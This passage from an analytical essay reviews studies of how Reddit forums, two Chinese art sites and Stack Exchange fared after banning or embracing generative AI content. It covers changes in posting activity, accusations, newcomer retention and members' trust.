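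Seven moderators said that AI posts had become less common since their rules took effect. This is the most direct evidence that bans reduce AI work, but it is weak because moderators can count only the AI posts they notice. They would see the same fall if members had become better at hiding their use of AI.

Still, a rule could plausibly change the behaviour of people who meant no harm. Some people who posted AI answers on r/AskHistorians seem to have admired the forum and wanted to join in, but lacked the knowledge to contribute. Once they learned that the forum didn't want such answers, they had good reason to stop. A rule has little effect on people who never intended to follow it, and one moderator noted that bots don't read the rules.

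A community may ban AI work because a disclosure rule has failed. The cryptocurrency forum r/CryptoCurrency at first let members write part of a post with AI if they said so. Many didn't say so, the quality of posts fell, and members voted for a ban. People who ignored the first rule may well ignore the second. But the ban does simplify moderators' work, because they no longer have to check whether a suspicious post was properly disclosed.

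A ban also doesn't settle what counts as AI use. One r/AskHistorians moderator would accept an answer that a German historian wrote herself and translated with ChatGPT. On r/WritingPrompts, some members argued that ChatGPT was a writing tool like a spellchecker, but the moderators rejected every use of it. Members of r/museum, a forum for sharing art, objected to AI art, so the moderators banned it. When the moderators slowly began to allow it again, members objected again.

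### Two Chinese art sites that chose opposite policies

The best evidence on human activity comes from two Chinese sites that made opposite decisions about AI in early 2023. Graffiti Kingdom, a site for original illustration, banned AI pictures on February 22. Lofter, a larger site for art, photography and fan work, launched an AI generator for profile pictures on March 6. Fu, Ghose and Huang found in *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* that artists then posted more on Graffiti Kingdom and less on Lofter.

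Each policy affected everyone on the site at once, so the researchers had no unaffected members to use for comparison. Instead, they compared artists who reached the same stage of membership before and after the policy. For example, artists who joined Graffiti Kingdom a year before the ban reached their thirteenth month just after it, while those who joined 15 to 19 months before the ban had already completed theirs. If the two groups had behaved alike at every earlier stage, a difference in the thirteenth month is probably due to the ban. The researchers tested how similar the groups had been and dropped the comparisons that failed one of their checks.

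Two of their analyses give results that are fairly easy to interpret:

| Months after the policy | Lofter: share of artists who posted anything | Lofter: number of works | Graffiti Kingdom: share of artists who posted anything | Graffiti Kingdom: number of works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Down 2.8 points | Down 23% | Up 1.6 points | Up 19% |
| 2 | Down 6.5 points | Down 45% | Up 1.4 points | Up 13% (could be chance) |
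| 3 | Down 6.6 points | Down 44% | Up 0.9 points | Down 7% (could be chance) |

The fall on Lofter is large and appears in every analysis, while the rise on Graffiti Kingdom is smaller and may not have lasted. About 16 more artists in every 1,000 posted in the first month after the ban, and about nine more in the third. An analysis that followed artists for six months found a small but clear rise throughout, but several others found no clear effect by the third month. Another, which tested for a sudden change at the date of the ban, implies the gain was gone after about a month. Fu (2026) says only, in a conference summary, that activity rose "at least in the short term".

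Some of that rise may also have been a reaction to Lofter's AI generator, not just to the ban. Lofter launched the generator 12 days after Graffiti Kingdom's ban, so artists who were angry with Lofter could have moved to a site that had just promised to exclude AI. The researchers found no AI announcements at the time on five other Chinese art sites, but the two sites they studied could still have affected each other.

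### Did artists respond to the policy's message?

Fu and colleagues argue that artists responded more to what each policy implied about the site's commitment to human creators and the competition they would face than to the generator or to enforcement. The best support for this comes from Lofter, which restricted its generator after one day and took it offline after two. The company then apologised twice and promised a plan to protect creators. Yet artists were still posting less six months later, even though they no longer had a generator to compete with.

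The artists who cut back most on Lofter were those who were popular, disliked AI, or also posted on other sites. Artists who opposed AI mainly wrote that they feared it would replace them, that its pictures were poor, or that it infringed copyright. NYU Stern's summary of the study, *When Adding is Subtracting*, concludes that how a platform introduces AI can influence whether contributors stay.

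This is good evidence that the generator itself was not the cause, but other fears could also have outlasted it. Lofter said it had not trained the generator on its users' pictures, but artists had no way to check. Lin found a similar drop on DeviantArt after that site launched a generator, and the main reason there seems to have been artists' fear that their work would be used for training. Lofter's artists may have stayed away because they no longer believed what the company said about their work.

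On Graffiti Kingdom, the effect of the ban's message is harder to separate from the effect of enforcement, because the site also announced that it would review earlier uploads and punish people who broke the rule. Artists may have posted more because they welcomed the principle, or because they expected the site to remove AI pictures that were taking their viewers. If competition was the reason, their extra posts don't show that anyone's trust had risen.

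The study measured uploads, which may reflect artists' trust in the people who run a site but are weak evidence of their trust in one another. An artist could post more on Graffiti Kingdom because the owners seem to be on her side, and still wonder whether AI made the site's most popular picture.

### Bans on question-and-answer sites

Researchers have studied bans more closely on Stack Exchange, a network of sites where people answer questions on subjects from programming to cookery. These aren't creative communities, but they also depend on volunteers. Eighteen of the sites banned AI answers within about four months of ChatGPT's release. Moderators identified AI answers using their own judgement and detection software, then removed the answers and sometimes suspended accounts.

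Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, compared communities that banned generative AI with similar ones that did not. After a ban, people asked 13% more questions. The average number of answers per question stayed the same, but the share of questions that got a satisfactory answer within the usual time fell by 3.3%. Both effects appeared only outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

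Questions increased most on topics where AI was unreliable and where people expected to interact with each other. Askers and answerers also began to write longer, more sociable posts. This suggests that a ban can attract people who want a reply from a person, which is also what many writers in a fan fiction archive want from a comment.

Earlier studies were less encouraging. *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* found that bans on the same network reduced the number and quality of questions and answers. *Unraveling the Impact* found that users of Stack Overflow, the network's large programming site, posted less after its ban and that fewer people contributed for the first time. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier research relied heavily on programming communities. Programmers often just want code that works, so they lose more when AI answers disappear.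 Art forums and writing groups are probably more like the non-technical communities, but nobody has tested this.

Even a well-enforced ban can't stop people from using AI elsewhere. TechRadar's *Quality decays exponentially following AI arrival* describes research in which Stack Overflow, despite its ban, lost people who answered questions. A fiction archive could likewise exclude every AI story and still lose readers who prefer to have a chatbot write stories for them.

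### Do accusations become rarer?

Nobody has compared accusations of AI use in the same creative community before and after a ban. In the art subreddits, accusations came faster where rules banned AI, although by late 2023 they were less hostile there than in forums with no rule on AI.

It makes sense that a ban would lead to quicker accusations, because members who suspect a picture is AI-made can get it removed instead of only complaining about it. Moderators may want them to try, and seven of the moderators in the interview study shared the work of enforcement with members. A rise in accusations could therefore mean that there is more AI work, that members are more suspicious, or that they are helping to enforce the rule.

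A ban might still prevent some arguments. A moderator of r/Zelda, a video game forum, recalled comment sections filling with the same dispute over AI art, in which some people attacked those who used it and others accused the critics of gatekeeping. A clear rule could end the dispute over whether AI art belongs there, but it would give members a new reason to argue about who had used it. A moderator of a political forum already treated accusations of AI use as incivility. Communities could reduce these quarrels by asking members to report suspicions privately. That would protect people from public shaming, but it wouldn't make the reports more accurate.

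Bans also seem to discourage newcomers who are open about using AI. These newcomers were about half as likely to post again in art subreddits with a ban as in those without a rule, which many members would call a success. Among all newcomers, however, Matatov and colleagues found that 23.5% returned where rules banned AI, compared with 18.7% where they didn't. The forums may have differed in other ways, so the bans may not explain the difference, but the figures don't suggest that bans drive away newcomers in general.

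### What a ban would have to change

Removing openly labelled AI works reduces competition but does nothing to restore trust, which in the lemons model depends on the hidden ones.

A ban could make matters worse. Suppose the thin-margin community from the earlier example has three hidden AI works and a few labelled ones, and 64 of its 100 human creators have stayed. When the community bans AI, most people who labelled their AI work leave, but two start hiding it. There are now five hidden works, enough to drive out every human creator if the audience knows the number. If the ban instead persuades the three people who were already hiding AI work to stop, and nobody else starts, the audience has no reason to pay less than full price, and honest creators can return.

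Which of these happens depends on how many people obey the ban, and the studies can't show how many do. The closest thing to a measure of trust comes from Stack Overflow, where answers received more upvotes after the ban. *Unraveling the Impact* takes this as a sign that users thought the answers were better. Users may have trusted the answers more, or the answers may have improved. People also upvote programming answers because they work, but someone who admires a drawing has no similar way to check who made it.

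Researchers could measure trust more directly by asking members, before and after a ban, how much of the community's work they think is AI-generated. They would need to compare the answers with the best available estimate of the true share, because a ban can make members too trusting by implying that a person made every picture on the site. This trust helps both honest artists and anyone still posting AI pictures in secret. If someone then exposes a popular member's AI pictures, other members have reason to doubt the moderators as well as the artist, and their trust could fall below its level before the ban.
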